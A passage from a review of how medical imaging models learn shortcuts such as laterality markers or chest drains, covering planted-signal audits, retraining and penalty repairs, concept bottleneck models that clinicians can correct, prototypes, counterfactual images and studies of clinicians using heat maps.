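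The generators could not always separate causes either. Darker surrounding skin made every classifier more likely to report melanoma, but DeGrave and colleagues could not tell whether the effect came from skin tone or lighting. The counts also don't measure how strongly an attribute affects a score, since they depend on how often the attribute occurs and how easily a dermatologist notices it.

### When nobody knows what to look for

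A reviewer can report only differences that people can see and name. DeGrave describes networks that recognise a patient's race from several kinds of radiological image, which no physician is known to have done. Researchers tested possible confounders but found no clear explanation. A heat map can't show what the network is using if the signal, like overall contrast, has no particular location. A diagnostic network that can recognise race could use it as a shortcut, and nobody would know which part of the image to edit to test for that.

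Adebayo and colleagues studied the problem by planting signals in images. They blurred the background of hand radiographs, added a hospital's initials to some films and a stripe to others, and repeated the experiment on knee radiographs and photographs of dogs. For each signal, they trained a faulty network that relied on it and compared that network with a sound one that did not. They scored the similarity of two heat maps on a scale where random images score near 0 and identical images score 1.

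On hand films that carried the initials, the faulty network's maps scored between 0.65 and 0.81, depending on the method, against an ideal map that highlighted only the initials. A tester who already suspects the initials can use these maps to confirm the fault. But the sound network's maps scored 0.46 to 0.61 against the same ideal, even though that network did not use the initials. A developer who trusted those maps might discard a sound model. When the wrong signal was blur, the maps were unreliable even for testers who knew to look for it.

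Someone who does not know about the initials may look only at films without them. On those films, three of the four methods produced different maps for the faulty and sound networks, with similarity scores of 0.35 to 0.39, which the researchers' scale classes as weak. But a developer usually has no sound version of the network for comparison, and even with one, the difference between the maps would not identify the initials as the cause, because they do not appear on these films.

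The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely would not recommend) to 5 (definitely would). Some participants knew about the possible false signals in advance. The table gives the median rating for faulty classifiers.

| What participants saw | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
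| Heat maps | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Influence of named patterns | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people somewhat more doubtful, but only one group rejected the faulty classifiers. That group had both a warning and a method for measuring how strongly a given pattern affects the output. The method was less prone to false alarms than the heat maps, but the user must name the pattern and illustrate it with examples, so it can't test a pattern that nobody has thought to name.

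Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more information than people can see. They planted a square, a stripe or noise in simple computer-generated images and trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks for each signal. They then trained a separate classifier to detect whether a single explanation came from a faulty network. On pictures of three-dimensional shapes, the classifier was right 99% to 100% of the time using integrated gradients maps, compared with 50% for guessing. It did almost as well on images that lacked the planted signal and belonged to a class the signal had never marked, where a person would see nothing unusual. On flat shapes, it was right 72% to 83% of the time.

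The two results are compatible. Adebayo and colleagues asked mainly whether people could find an unknown signal, while Cardozo and colleagues asked whether the maps contained any trace of it. Cardozo and colleagues' classifier had already learned the signal from 70 faulty networks that all relied on it. A hospital with one chest-film model has no such collection of networks. To build one, the model's developers would first have to guess which shortcut to plant, although a detector trained on many different shortcuts might conceivably recognise a new one.

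### Changing the training data

The doctors who found the asthma rule could delete a single term from their model, but an image network has no single term for a laterality marker. Correcting it usually requires retraining the network on different films or with a different objective.

Removing the marker from the images may not fix the model. DeGrave reports that the COVID-19 team cropped every film to its central 75% and retrained the network, but performance at other hospitals did not improve. The markers had certainly affected the scores, so the network probably had other shortcuts to use, such as body position or the size of the lungs in the frame. Randomly varying the training films also made little difference. The AUC at the other hospitals went from 0.76 to 0.79 for one dataset and from 0.70 to 0.69 for the other, and neither change was statistically significant.

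Masking everything except the lungs is a stricter version of cropping. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, by Bassi and Attux, reports that with this masking the heat maps matched areas that radiologists considered important, but the experiments still showed bias from the dataset. The lung area itself can contain a shortcut, for example if one hospital's machine produces sharper images.

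Training on better films worked after cropping had failed. The COVID-19 team assembled a third dataset with positive and negative films from the same hospitals over the same period. It had about a twentieth as many films as the earlier Valencian dataset, but the network trained on it reached an AUC of 0.80 on the outside films, up from 0.70. Some of the network's heat maps still highlighted suspicious areas.

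Developers can also check a dataset before they train on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each test for one property, such as sharpness or contrast. If a network can separate the positive films from the negative ones, the property it tests for is a possible shortcut. The tests found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but found neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. This method can detect properties that no heat map can display, but only if somebody has built a test for them.

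If new films are unavailable, developers can rebalance the old ones. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) trained networks to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) on films chosen so that the patient's sex predicted the diagnosis 95% of the time. Of 1,000 such films, about 475 would show men with an effusion, 475 women without one, 25 women with one and 25 men without. Rebalancing shows the network films from the two smaller groups about 19 times as often as before, so that sex no longer predicts the label. This requires at least a few films that break the pattern. The first two COVID-19 datasets had none, because every film from a given collection had the same label.

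### Penalising the use of a shortcut

The other approach changes what the training rewards, by adding a penalty to the error on the labels:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{labels}} + \lambda\, P$$

Here $P$ measures how much the network uses the shortcut, and $\lambda$ sets the weight on $P$. If $\lambda$ is too small, the network keeps using the shortcut, and if it is too large, the network may also lose useful information.

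In one version, a radiologist marks the relevant region on the training films, and $P$ grows with the credit that falls outside it. This works well for a marker in the corner of a film, but less well for a drain that crosses the diseased area, and it doesn't help with contrast or sex, which have no region to mark. The radiologist also has to do a great deal of marking. In Kina and Petersen's comparison, their adjustment of scores for patients with and without a drain did better than a method that needs such marks.

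Other versions apply the penalty to the numbers inside the network. In adversarial training, developers train a second classifier to predict the patient's sex from those numbers, and penalise the first network when the prediction is correct. Alternatively, they can split the numbers into one group for the disease and one for sex, and penalise any statistical dependence between the groups. Müller and Berens tried three measures of dependence. The table gives the AUC for effusion on the ordinary test films and on films where they had reversed the link between effusion and sex.

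| Repair | Ordinary films | Link reversed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Distance correlation with rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 |

Two of the penalties failed almost completely on their own, and one of them also made the network worse on ordinary films. Simple rebalancing did about as well as the best of the more complicated methods, but it did not remove all information about sex from the network. From the numbers reserved for the disease, a simple classifier could still guess the patient's sex correctly 67% of the time, compared with 85% before the repair and 54% after rebalancing with distance correlation. The network could evidently retain this information without relying on it much for the diagnosis.

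Kina and Petersen found something similar with chest drains. They also retrained only the network's last layer on a small balanced set, which raised the harmonic mean of the AUCs for films with and without the usual link between drain and disease from 0.37 to 0.56. Adjusting the scores gave 0.73. Since neither repair changed the earlier layers, those layers must have already been detecting signs of the disease, while the last layer gave the drain too much weight.

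Most of these repairs require information about which films contain the shortcut, and that information can be unreliable. Kina and Petersen used a drain detector that had an AUC of 0.84 when tested on only 60 films. They kept only the films with the highest and lowest drain scores, but a hospital can't exclude patients whose scores are uncertain. *SpurCon* (2026) tries to reduce the labelling work by predicting which images contain an artefact from a few expert-marked examples. It reports better results than earlier repairs on three datasets, two of them medical.

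Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping &amp; Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, automated the search for the shortcut as well. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal numbers into many simpler features, and picked out the suspicious features automatically. They then penalised the network whenever its output depended on them:

$$P = \mathbb{E}\big[\nu^2\big]$$

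Here $\nu$ measures how much the output responds to a suspicious feature, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over training films. The network may still detect a drain, as long as the drain doesn't change the diagnosis. On chest films in which researchers had planted a false association, accuracy for the worst-served group of patients rose to the ceiling for the task. This is promising, but an ordinary hospital dataset may contain several shortcuts that overlap with real signs of disease.

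### Testing the repaired model

A failed repair can look like a success on ordinary films. *MIMM-X* (2025) tested repairs on networks that detected pleural effusion, with sex, age and a third factor as shortcuts.

| Repair | Accuracy on validation films | Accuracy with shortcuts reversed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4% | 57.4% |
| Distance correlation | 87.0% | 54.9% |
| Rebalancing | 74.2% | 69.4% |
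| MIMM-X | 81.7% | 70.2% |

A developer who looked only at the validation films would choose distance correlation, which was the worst of the four once the shortcuts stopped working. Both repairs that helped lowered accuracy on the validation films, presumably because the shortcuts had been raising it. A repaired model therefore needs testing on patients in whom the shortcut would give the wrong answer, such as people with an untreated pneumothorax and no drain.

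Passing that test shows that the model no longer relies on one shortcut. The results from the cropped COVID-19 films suggest that a network can replace a lost shortcut with another, so the developer has to repeat the audit on the retrained model, starting with data from outside hospitals and new heat maps. The earlier edits are also worth repeating. Swapping the marker once moved the score from one in a million to 50%, and it should now barely change the score.

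If the training used the network's internal numbers, later checks on those numbers need more care. Fel and colleagues found that penalising a feature can shift its information to a different combination of internal numbers, where the original detector no longer finds it. In most of their experiments, a newly fitted detector could still find it. A developer who wants to know whether a retrained network still represents chest drains should therefore fit a new detector instead of reusing the one from training.

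## Explanations a clinician can check or edit: named findings, similar cases and altered images

Retraining happens away from the clinic, and a clinician who uses the repaired network still sees only a score and perhaps a heat map. Some systems give the clinician something to compare with the image, such as a list of named findings, a similar case with a known diagnosis, or an altered copy of the image that changes the model's answer. With a list of findings, the clinician may also be able to change an entry and get a new diagnosis.

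### From image to findings to diagnosis

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. One part scores the image for a set of named clinical findings, called concepts, and the other calculates the diagnosis from those scores alone. The findings form the bottleneck, since all information about the image has to pass through them. In a common version, which Ma and Gilhuijs (2026), in *Less Annotation, More Interpretation*, apply to breast and lung images, the steps are:

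1. A convolutional network reduces the image to a list of numbers, as the DenseNet-121 does with a chest film.
2. For each finding, the software takes a weighted sum of those numbers and uses the sigmoid to convert it into a score from 0 to 1.
3. It takes another weighted sum, this time of the finding scores, and converts that into a probability of disease.
4. If a clinician disagrees with a finding, they overwrite its score with 1 for present or 0 for absent, and the software repeats step 3.

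Step 3 in symbols is:

$$z = b + \sum_k w_k c_k$$

Here $c_k$ is the score for finding $k$, $w_k$ is its weight and $b$ is a constant. The sigmoid converts the total $z$ into the probability. In an invented example of a correction, a skin-lesion model uses three findings and reports that one of them, a blue-white veil, is present. This is a hazy patch that can indicate melanoma. The dermatologist sees that the supposed veil is a reflection and sets the finding to absent.

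| Finding | Weight | Model's score | Contribution | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular pigment network | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Blue-white veil | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Irregular streaks | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Constant | | | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Total | | | −0.3 | −2.1 |
| Probability of melanoma | | | 0.43 | 0.11 |

If the dermatologist had confirmed the veil instead, its score would have risen from 0.9 to 1 and the probability from 0.43 to 0.48. Like an override, the correction does not change the model.

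The model combines its variables in the same way as the logistic regression in the pneumonia project, except that a network supplies them. This gives the clinician a check that a heat map does not. A dermatologist can look for a blue-white veil without relying on the network or knowing anything about it. The weights are harder to judge from a single patient, because the dermatologist can see that a veil counts for 2.0 but can't tell from the lesion whether that number is right.

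Training such a model usually requires experts to label the findings on many images, which is expensive. Ma and Gilhuijs reduced this work by using how often each finding occurs in benign and malignant cases. They also set each weight's starting value to the difference in log-odds of cancer with and without the finding:

$$w_k = \operatorname{logit} P(\text{cancer} \mid \text{finding present}) - \operatorname{logit} P(\text{cancer} \mid \text{finding absent})$$

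If 60% of breast masses with spiky margins were malignant and 20% of the others were, the weight for spiky margins would start at about 1.8. With findings labelled for only one patient in ten, the method raised the average AUC for detecting findings in breast masses from 0.619 to 0.741. Off-the-shelf models that match images to text descriptions need no such labels, but they scored around 0.50, no better than guessing. Even the improved model makes many mistakes about findings for a clinician to correct.

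### What corrections have achieved

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *NeRD*, tested corrections on 395 images of skin lesions, each either melanoma or not. Their system, a language model that can read images, writes a short list of findings followed by a diagnosis. After a correction, it writes the diagnosis again. They compared it with a concept bottleneck model that scores all 28 possible findings.

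| | Yang and colleagues' system | Concept bottleneck model |
|---|---|---|
| Findings per image | 6 on average | 28 |
| Images corrected | 73 | 82 |
| Corrections per image | 2.26 | 6.56 |
| Accuracy before | 80.76% | 78.99% |
| Accuracy after | 85.82% | 83.04% |

The new system gained about 20 correct diagnoses and the bottleneck model about 16. The shorter list saves the clinician work, but a language model does not have to add up its findings by a fixed formula, so nobody can recalculate its diagnosis by hand. About 53 of the 73 corrected images still had the wrong diagnosis.

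The team corrected findings only on images that the model had misdiagnosed, so accuracy could not fall. A dermatologist does not know in advance which diagnoses are wrong, so they would also correct findings on lesions that the model had diagnosed correctly, and some of those diagnoses might then become wrong.

Ma and Gilhuijs corrected every finding that was on the wrong side of its threshold, whether or not the diagnosis was right. They measured the result using AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

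| Task | AUC before | AUC after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast masses | 0.825 | 0.836 | 0.011 |
| Breast calcifications | 0.767 | 0.801 | 0.034 |
| Lung nodules | 0.764 | 0.903 | 0.139 |

For breast masses, even a reader who never made a mistake about a finding would have improved the model very little. The gain for lung nodules was large, but it might be smaller if malignancy were judged by biopsy. The dataset's malignancy label was a rating by radiologists, who had also rated most of the findings, so replacing the model's findings with theirs naturally brings its output closer to their opinion.

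A correction can also pass through several calculations. *TRACE* (Tarek, Saber and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. The model compares two MRI scans and classifies the patient's status as complete response to treatment, partial response, stable disease or progression. Published criteria define these categories, with growth of 40% or more in tumour volume, for example, counting as progression. The network estimates the tumour's size on each scan, fixed formulas calculate the percentage changes and check them against the thresholds, and a trained final part chooses the category.

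Suppose the network measures 10 cubic centimetres on the earlier scan and 12 on the later one, a rise of 20%, which is within the range for stable disease. If a radiologist corrects the later volume to 15, the software recalculates the rise as 50% and marks the threshold for progression as crossed. In the team's walkthrough, the model had classified a patient with a growing tumour as having a complete response. When the researchers replaced two wrong volumes, the output changed to progression.

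The category can be wrong even when the measurements are correct. When Tarek and colleagues applied the published thresholds to the reference measurements, the rules missed 41% of progressions and all 26 complete responses. They suspect that the specialists who assigned the categories had also considered steroid treatment, the patient's general decline and disease that is hard to measure. The model has no entry for any of these, so a clinician who knows about them can override the output but cannot correct it by editing the findings.

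All of these experiments used the dataset's reference labels to make corrections. A clinician has no such labels and may be unsure about the same findings that the model got wrong, since faint or ambiguous signs are difficult for both. The reference can also be questionable, as in the brain-tumour study, where the "true" volumes came from another program that outlines tumours automatically. Recalculating the prediction does not protect against a mistaken edit. If a dermatologist wrongly removes the veil from a real melanoma, the probability falls from 0.43 to 0.11, just as it does when the supposed veil is a reflection.

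### Scores that carry hidden information

A finding's score can include information unrelated to the finding. Suppose a skin model usually scores irregular borders at about 0.7, but at 0.95 in photographs taken under the lamp of a clinic that treats mostly melanoma. The dermatologist sees a high score for an irregular border, checks the lesion and agrees. But the extra 0.25 comes from the lamp, and it raises the model's predicted probability of melanoma. Researchers call this leakage, and it can hide a shortcut behind a legitimate finding.

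Leakage depends partly on how developers train the two parts. In joint training, they train both at once, so the network can adjust its finding scores in any way that improves the diagnosis. In independent training, the diagnostic part learns from the true findings instead of the network's scores. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) cites research from 2021 that found the scores carried extra information after joint training, and that this was less of a problem after independent training. The same research suggested that under every kind of training, the scores often respond to parts of the image unrelated to the finding.

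Galliamov and colleagues' results on bird photographs suggest that leakage can raise a model's accuracy. Two jointly trained models identified features such as wing colour equally well, with 95.6% accuracy. The model that passed graded scores to its second part named the right species 70.8% of the time, compared with 65.0% for the model that passed only yes or no. Graded scores might help by conveying legitimate doubt about a feature. But with independent training they gave no advantage (63.9%, compared with 64.4% for yes or no), so the gain more likely came from hidden information.

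Yang and colleagues' results on a second skin dataset fit the same pattern. A model trained on findings and diagnoses together got 80% of findings and 88% of diagnoses right. A model trained on the findings first and the diagnoses afterwards got 92% of findings right but only 77% of diagnoses. It is hard to explain how the joint model diagnosed better from less accurate findings unless its finding scores also carried other information. A hospital that compared the two by diagnostic accuracy would choose the joint model, even though its scores represent the named findings less faithfully.

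Leakage also interferes with correction. When the dermatologist replaces 0.95 with 1, the hidden information about the lamp disappears along with the original score. Losing that information helps if it was a shortcut, but may worsen the diagnosis if it was a real sign of disease missing from the list of findings. Galliamov and colleagues reduce leakage by penalizing image information that the findings do not need during training, although they tested this on birds, animals and everyday objects. Tarek and colleagues prevent image data from bypassing their measurements, but acknowledge that the internal numbers accompanying each measurement may still carry some of that data.

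### Correct edits that make the diagnosis worse

A correct edit can make a prediction worse even without leakage. Suppose the lesion in the worked example is a melanoma with an irregular pigment network and irregular streaks but no blue-white veil, so the model has all three findings wrong. Correcting all of them gives a total of 1.5 + 1.0 − 2.5 = 0 and a probability of 0.50, a little better than the original 0.43. A dermatologist who notices and corrects only the false veil gets 0.11, because the veil had been compensating for the two signs that the model missed.

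Tarek and colleagues saw a similar effect. Without corrections, their model's F1 score, which combines sensitivity and precision, averaged 0.48 over the four categories. They then replaced between one and eight of the model's values with reference values. The average rose to 0.58 when they followed the order that had helped most on the same patients, but fell to 0.39 when the order was random. In random order, performance dropped below that of the uncorrected model after more than two replacements, probably because related values can contradict each other when only some are corrected. A radiologist would not choose values at random, but would not know the best order either, because the team used the patients' true categories to find it.

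The diagnostic part may also have adapted to the network's mistakes. If the network regularly underestimates a volume, the diagnostic part can learn to compensate, and the correct volume can then lead to a wrong diagnosis. To prevent this, Tarek and colleagues randomly replaced estimated measurements with reference values during training and penalised the model when this changed its output. In a comparison on one fifth of the data, removing the penalty lowered the F1 score from 0.70 to 0.35.

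Developers can train a model specifically to make harmful corrections rarer, but a November 2026 audit found that this can make helpful corrections weaker as well. Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, measured each correction by the change in the model's loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the true diagnosis. If the lesion in the example is a melanoma, moving from 0.43 to 0.11 raises the loss by about 1.4. If it is benign, the same edit lowers the loss by about 0.4. Averaging the rises and the falls separately gives

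$$\text{loss after correction} = \text{loss before} + \text{harm} - \text{help}$$

A model that ignored every correction would show neither harm nor help from correction, so a developer who reports only the harm could make an unresponsive model look safe.

The audit used breast ultrasound images from three sources, on which experts had labelled six kinds of finding, such as the shape and margin of a mass. Lai and colleagues compared two ways of training on corrected findings. One minimised the average loss over the possible corrections, and the other the loss for the worst correction. They gave both models the same starting prediction and applied the same corrections. The table shows what changed under worst-case training when the training and test images came from the same source.

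| Image source | Harm removed | Help lost |
|---|---|---|
| A private hospital collection | 0.0081 | 0.0173 |
| BUSI647 | 0.0202 | 0.0390 |
| BUS-BRA | 0.0390 | 0.0731 |

Worst-case training reduced help more than it reduced harm in all 21 comparisons, which covered every combination of training and test sources. In a separate test with two corrections per patient, models chosen for low harm fixed between 0.7 and 3.4 fewer wrong diagnoses per 100 patients than models chosen by overall loss.

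Corrections can also appear to do less harm when a model's initial predictions are worse, because there is less room to worsen them. In Lai and colleagues' tests on bird photographs, a penalty on this harm reduced it for all 80 sets of features, but the loss after correction was higher for all 80, almost entirely because the predictions were worse before correction.

The 21 comparisons share images and models, so they are weaker evidence than 21 separate studies would be. The models were also poor at recognising findings. On BUS-BRA, they did worse on every kind of finding than a program that always guessed the most common answer, and worst-case training did net harm only where the models predicted findings badly. A test on 146 reserved patients gave a result in the same direction but was too small to be conclusive. The accounting identity holds regardless of these limits, so a report of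 harm needs to include the corresponding figure for help.

### Images from new sources

Findings can look different between hospitals, which undermines the part of the model that a clinician is supposed to check. In *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification*, He, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained concept models to identify five types of white blood cell. One model correctly identified 99.77% of cells from its original source but 37.35% from another. The cell fluid was mostly blue in the original images and pink in the new ones, because laboratories stain cells differently. A model built on a different network reached 75.06% on the new images. For skin lesions, accuracy fell from 75.28% to 65.72% on a dataset with more varied skin tones and rarer diseases. He, Tang and colleagues did not test ordinary networks, which might have lost just as much accuracy.

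The researchers state that clinicians' corrections do not consistently help on images from new sources, but their experiments tested an automatic adjustment, not clinicians' corrections. The adjustment compares each finding's scores on a few new images with its usual scores, then ignores findings that are erratic for most cell types and doubles some that have become too weak. With four images per cell type, accuracy on the new blood cells rose from 37.35% to 54.99%. With eight, it rose only to 50.86%, so the method is not very stable. On skin lesions, four images per class raised accuracy from 65.72% to 70.28%.

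Retraining on the same four images per cell type worked better at the new source, with 75.71% accuracy, but accuracy at the original source fell to 62.96%. A hospital that uses the model only on its own patients might accept that. However, the new images had labels for the cell type but not for the findings, so after retraining, a score called "cytoplasm colour" might no longer measure the colour of the cytoplasm, and checking it would then tell the clinician little.

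### Clinicians and a concept model for fetal ultrasound

In *Clinical validation of explainable AI for fetal growth scans*, Bashir, Lin and colleagues (2025) showed a concept model to people who might use it. To estimate a fetus's weight, a clinician has to capture the head, abdomen and thigh bone at particular angles. The model outlines the anatomy in each image, scores properties such as symmetry, magnification and whether the ends of the bone are clear, and uses them to judge whether the image is good enough to measure. A clinician can check the outlines and scores against the image on the screen. If the model reports that one end of the thigh bone is unclear, they can look at it and move the probe. This helps them correct the scan, which is easier than correcting a diagnosis.

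Overall accuracy was 96.3%, but this overstates the model's performance because most of its development images were unrelated views, such as the spine or placenta, which it recognised almost perfectly. When it classified a head image as good enough, it was right only 57% of the time. Two experts checked 120 images and agreed with the outlines in 83.3% of cases and with the property scores in 74.2%.

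The team then asked 46 clinicians from six hospitals to rate the explanations for 12 images each. The clinicians rated the property scores useful 75.0% of the time and the outlines 72.4% of the time. Experts rated the property scores useful most often (80.1%), followed by obstetricians (77.7%) and trainees (66.7%), although trainees presumably need feedback most. Clinicians also tended to rate explanations as less useful for poor images, even though those are the images that need fixing.

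These ratings show that most of the clinicians, who had volunteered, liked the explanations. The team did not test whether the explanations improved anyone's scans or patient care. The clinicians also could not change a property they disagreed with, which Bashir and colleagues list as a limitation. The study therefore supports the idea that clinicians can use named findings as feedback, but it does not show whether they can use them to correct a model.

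### Prototypes and similar cases

A clinician can also check a model against earlier patients. Prototype models do this as part of the calculation. During training, the network learns a set of typical image patches for each diagnosis, usually taken from training images. For a new image, it finds the patch that best matches each prototype and adds up the matches:

$$z = b + \sum_j w_j \max_{u,v}\ s\big(A(u,v), P_j\big)$$

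Here $A(u,v)$ is the list of internal numbers for the patch at position $(u,v)$, $P_j$ is prototype $j$, and $s$ measures how similar they are. The screen can show the edge of a patient's lung nodule beside the edge of an earlier patient's nodule that a biopsy proved malignant. A radiologist can judge whether the two edges share a feature that matters and check the earlier patient's diagnosis. Because each match is one term in a sum, an interface could let the radiologist delete a poor match and recalculate the sum.

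The similarity score is harder to verify. The network compares internal numbers, so it may match two patches because of their blur or brightness, while the radiologist notices that both have spiky edges. The explanation would then be plausible but not faithful. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues adapted a prototype model to estimate fetal age. They found that the model's predictions helped ten clinicians, but adding the explanations made no significant further difference.

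Case retrieval can work with an ordinary network. The software stores the network's internal numbers for many past images, finds the images whose numbers are closest to the new patient's, and shows them with their confirmed diagnoses. Those diagnoses give the clinician information from outside the model's answer. If the tool reports a pneumothorax but four of the five closest films show skin folds, the radiologist has a good reason to look again. If every similar film has a chest drain, the radiologist may suspect that the model is relying on the drain as a shortcut instead of detecting the pneumothorax itself.

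However, the retrieved cases may not explain the score, because the software measures similarity using every number the network computes for a film, including those that do not affect this diagnosis. Suppose the network represents each film by two numbers and adds them with weights of 2 and 0 to get the score. A new film with the numbers 1 and 5 scores 2. A stored film with 3 and 5 is two units away and scores 6, while another with 1 and 8 is three units away and scores 2. The software would retrieve the first stored film as the more similar one, even though the second has the same score as the new film.

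Influence functions, as Ud Din and colleagues describe them, estimate how a prediction would differ if the developers had left out a particular training image. A clinician who looks at the most influential images might find one with the wrong label, which a developer could fix. But an influential image may not resemble the patient's, and the clinician cannot confirm the estimate without retraining the network.

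### Altered images

A counterfactual image is an altered version of the patient's image that the model would classify differently. The software looks for the smallest change that moves the score across the threshold:

$$\min_{x'}\ d(x, x') \quad \text{such that } f(x') < t$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x'$ is the altered one, $d$ measures the difference between them, $f$ is the model's score and $t$ is the threshold. This version is for a flagged image. For an unflagged image, the score has to rise above $t$ instead.

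The audits of the COVID-19 and skin-lesion models used altered images to find shortcuts across many patients. For a single patient, a radiologist can compare the original film with the altered one. If the software removed a pneumothorax flag by softening a skin fold and leaving the edge of the lung unchanged, the radiologist can see that the fold mattered to the score. Anyone with access to the model can test part of this explanation directly by running the model on the altered film and checking that the score falls.

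As in the COVID-19 audit, this test cannot separate the effects of several changes made at once. Many different small changes might also push the score across the threshold, but the software displays only one. A film that the model now scores as normal does not show what this patient's lungs would look like without the disease, and a radiologist who assumed it did would be misled. If the model relies on chest drains, for example, the software could remove the drain, leave the collapsed lung in place and still get a negative result. A radiologist who noticed that the lung was still collapsed would have strong evidence of a mistake.

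Clinicians have evaluated named findings, similar cases and altered images less often than heat maps. Of the 51 studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, 37 used attribution methods such as heat maps, 11 used examples such as prototypes or counterfactual images, and six used concepts.

### Signs of error inside a segmentation model

Clinicians have to look at findings, similar cases and altered images to use them, and a clinician with hundreds of scans cannot examine every one closely. *Medical AI Encodes a "Feeling of Error"* (Ma, Peng and colleagues, September 2026) uses a network's internal features to pick out the scans most in need of checking. The networks outline tumours, a task called segmentation. Ma, Peng and colleagues counted an outline as a failure if it overlapped too little with the reference outline.

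The team used sparse autoencoders to break the network's internal numbers into 1,536 simpler features at each of six stages of its calculation. On prostate scans, fewer features were active, and their activity was weaker, when the network's outline failed than when it succeeded. In one pair of examples, features corresponding to zones of the prostate were active in both scans, but a feature corresponding to tumour was strong only in the scan with the successful outline. The team then trained a separate classifier to predict failures from the features.

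They tested this classifier on 158 prostate scans from a dataset not used in training. It separated failures from successes with an AUC of 0.736, while four measures of the model's confidence scored between 0.480 and 0.531. In Chapagai and colleagues' chest-film study, however, the confidence margin remained somewhat useful at new hospitals. An AUC of 0.736 is modest, and an alarm based on this classifier would miss many failures or raise many false alarms.

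Some of the features have recognisable meanings. The software labelled a feature when its active area overlapped enough with an annotated part of the anatomy, and two radiologists agreed with all the labels in a sample. But some of the features that best predicted failure had no recognisable meaning. When one of these features raises an alarm, a clinician can read the scan again but cannot check the reason for the alarm the way they could check for a blue-white veil.

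The system can also correct an outline by erasing the parts it flags as likely to be wrong. Because it only erases, it may remove a false tumour but cannot restore one the network missed. It needs access to the network's internal numbers, which a vendor may not give a hospital. Ma and colleagues also had to train separate autoencoders for each type of cancer.

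## Accepting or overriding the model: experiments with clinicians

Experiments on whether clinicians accept or override a model usually compare how well they diagnose without help, with the model's answer, and with the answer plus an explanation. Average accuracy can mislead, because a model that is usually right tends to raise it even if clinicians follow every answer blindly. To learn whether an explanation helps clinicians correct the model's mistakes, researchers have to look separately at the patients for whom the model was wrong.

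### A sound model and a biased one

For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read nine vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest radiograph. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

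Two vignettes included no model output, to set a baseline. Six included output, three from a standard model and three from a model the team had deliberately biased. The team randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the scores and 231 to see the scores alone.

One of the biased models gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heat maps highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in these older patients. The maps therefore pointed to the model's shortcut, which is about as much as a heat map can reveal.

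| Help given | Change from baseline, in points (95% interval) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 73.0% |
| Standard model, scores only | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | 75.9% |
| Standard model, scores and maps | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) | 77.4% |
| Biased model, scores only | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | 61.7% |
| Biased model, scores and maps | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) | 63.9% |

The scores and maps together produced a gain of 4.4 points, and the scores alone produced 2.9. With the biased model, clinicians who saw maps did 2.3 points better than those who did not, but the interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so the difference may be due to chance. The study can't rule out a modest benefit, but even 7.2 points would have left more than a third of the damage from the biased model.

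### Why the clinicians did not act on the maps

Sarah Jabbour told the University of Michigan that the clinician has to understand "what the explanation is communicating". With the pneumonia model, the clinician has to notice that the colour lies over bone, know that bone is irrelevant to diagnosing pneumonia, conclude that the score depends on the bone, and then set the score aside. A heat map shows only where the colour lies, and a bright patch over the ribs gives no hint of bone density, let alone age. The ribs also lie in front of the lungs on a chest film, so a doctor could easily think the patch marks the lung behind them.

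A clinician who does all this correctly must still rely on their own reading of the case to make a diagnosis, and the clinicians' baseline accuracy was only 73%. Recognising the bias could undo the harm, but the map gives no further help with the patient.

Clinicians may also not look closely enough at explanations when it matters. Ud Din and colleagues describe an eye-tracking experiment in which physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe. In another experiment they describe, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms, and neither heat maps alone nor heat maps with numerical descriptions reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions. Researchers had designed those explanations by hand, so a faulty heat-map method is unlikely to explain the result.

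### Neurosurgeons grading brain tumours

Jabbour and colleagues compared a sound model with a biased one, but even a sound model makes mistakes, so this doesn't directly compare right answers with wrong ones. A neurosurgery study by Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation* (2024), allows that comparison. In it, 35 neurosurgeons, 21 of them residents, tried to distinguish glioblastoma from less aggressive gliomas on 25 MRI scans. For each scan, they gave their own answer, saw the model's answer and answered again, then saw a heat map and gave a final answer. The team had tested 16 ways of making the map and picked SmoothGrad as the most faithful.

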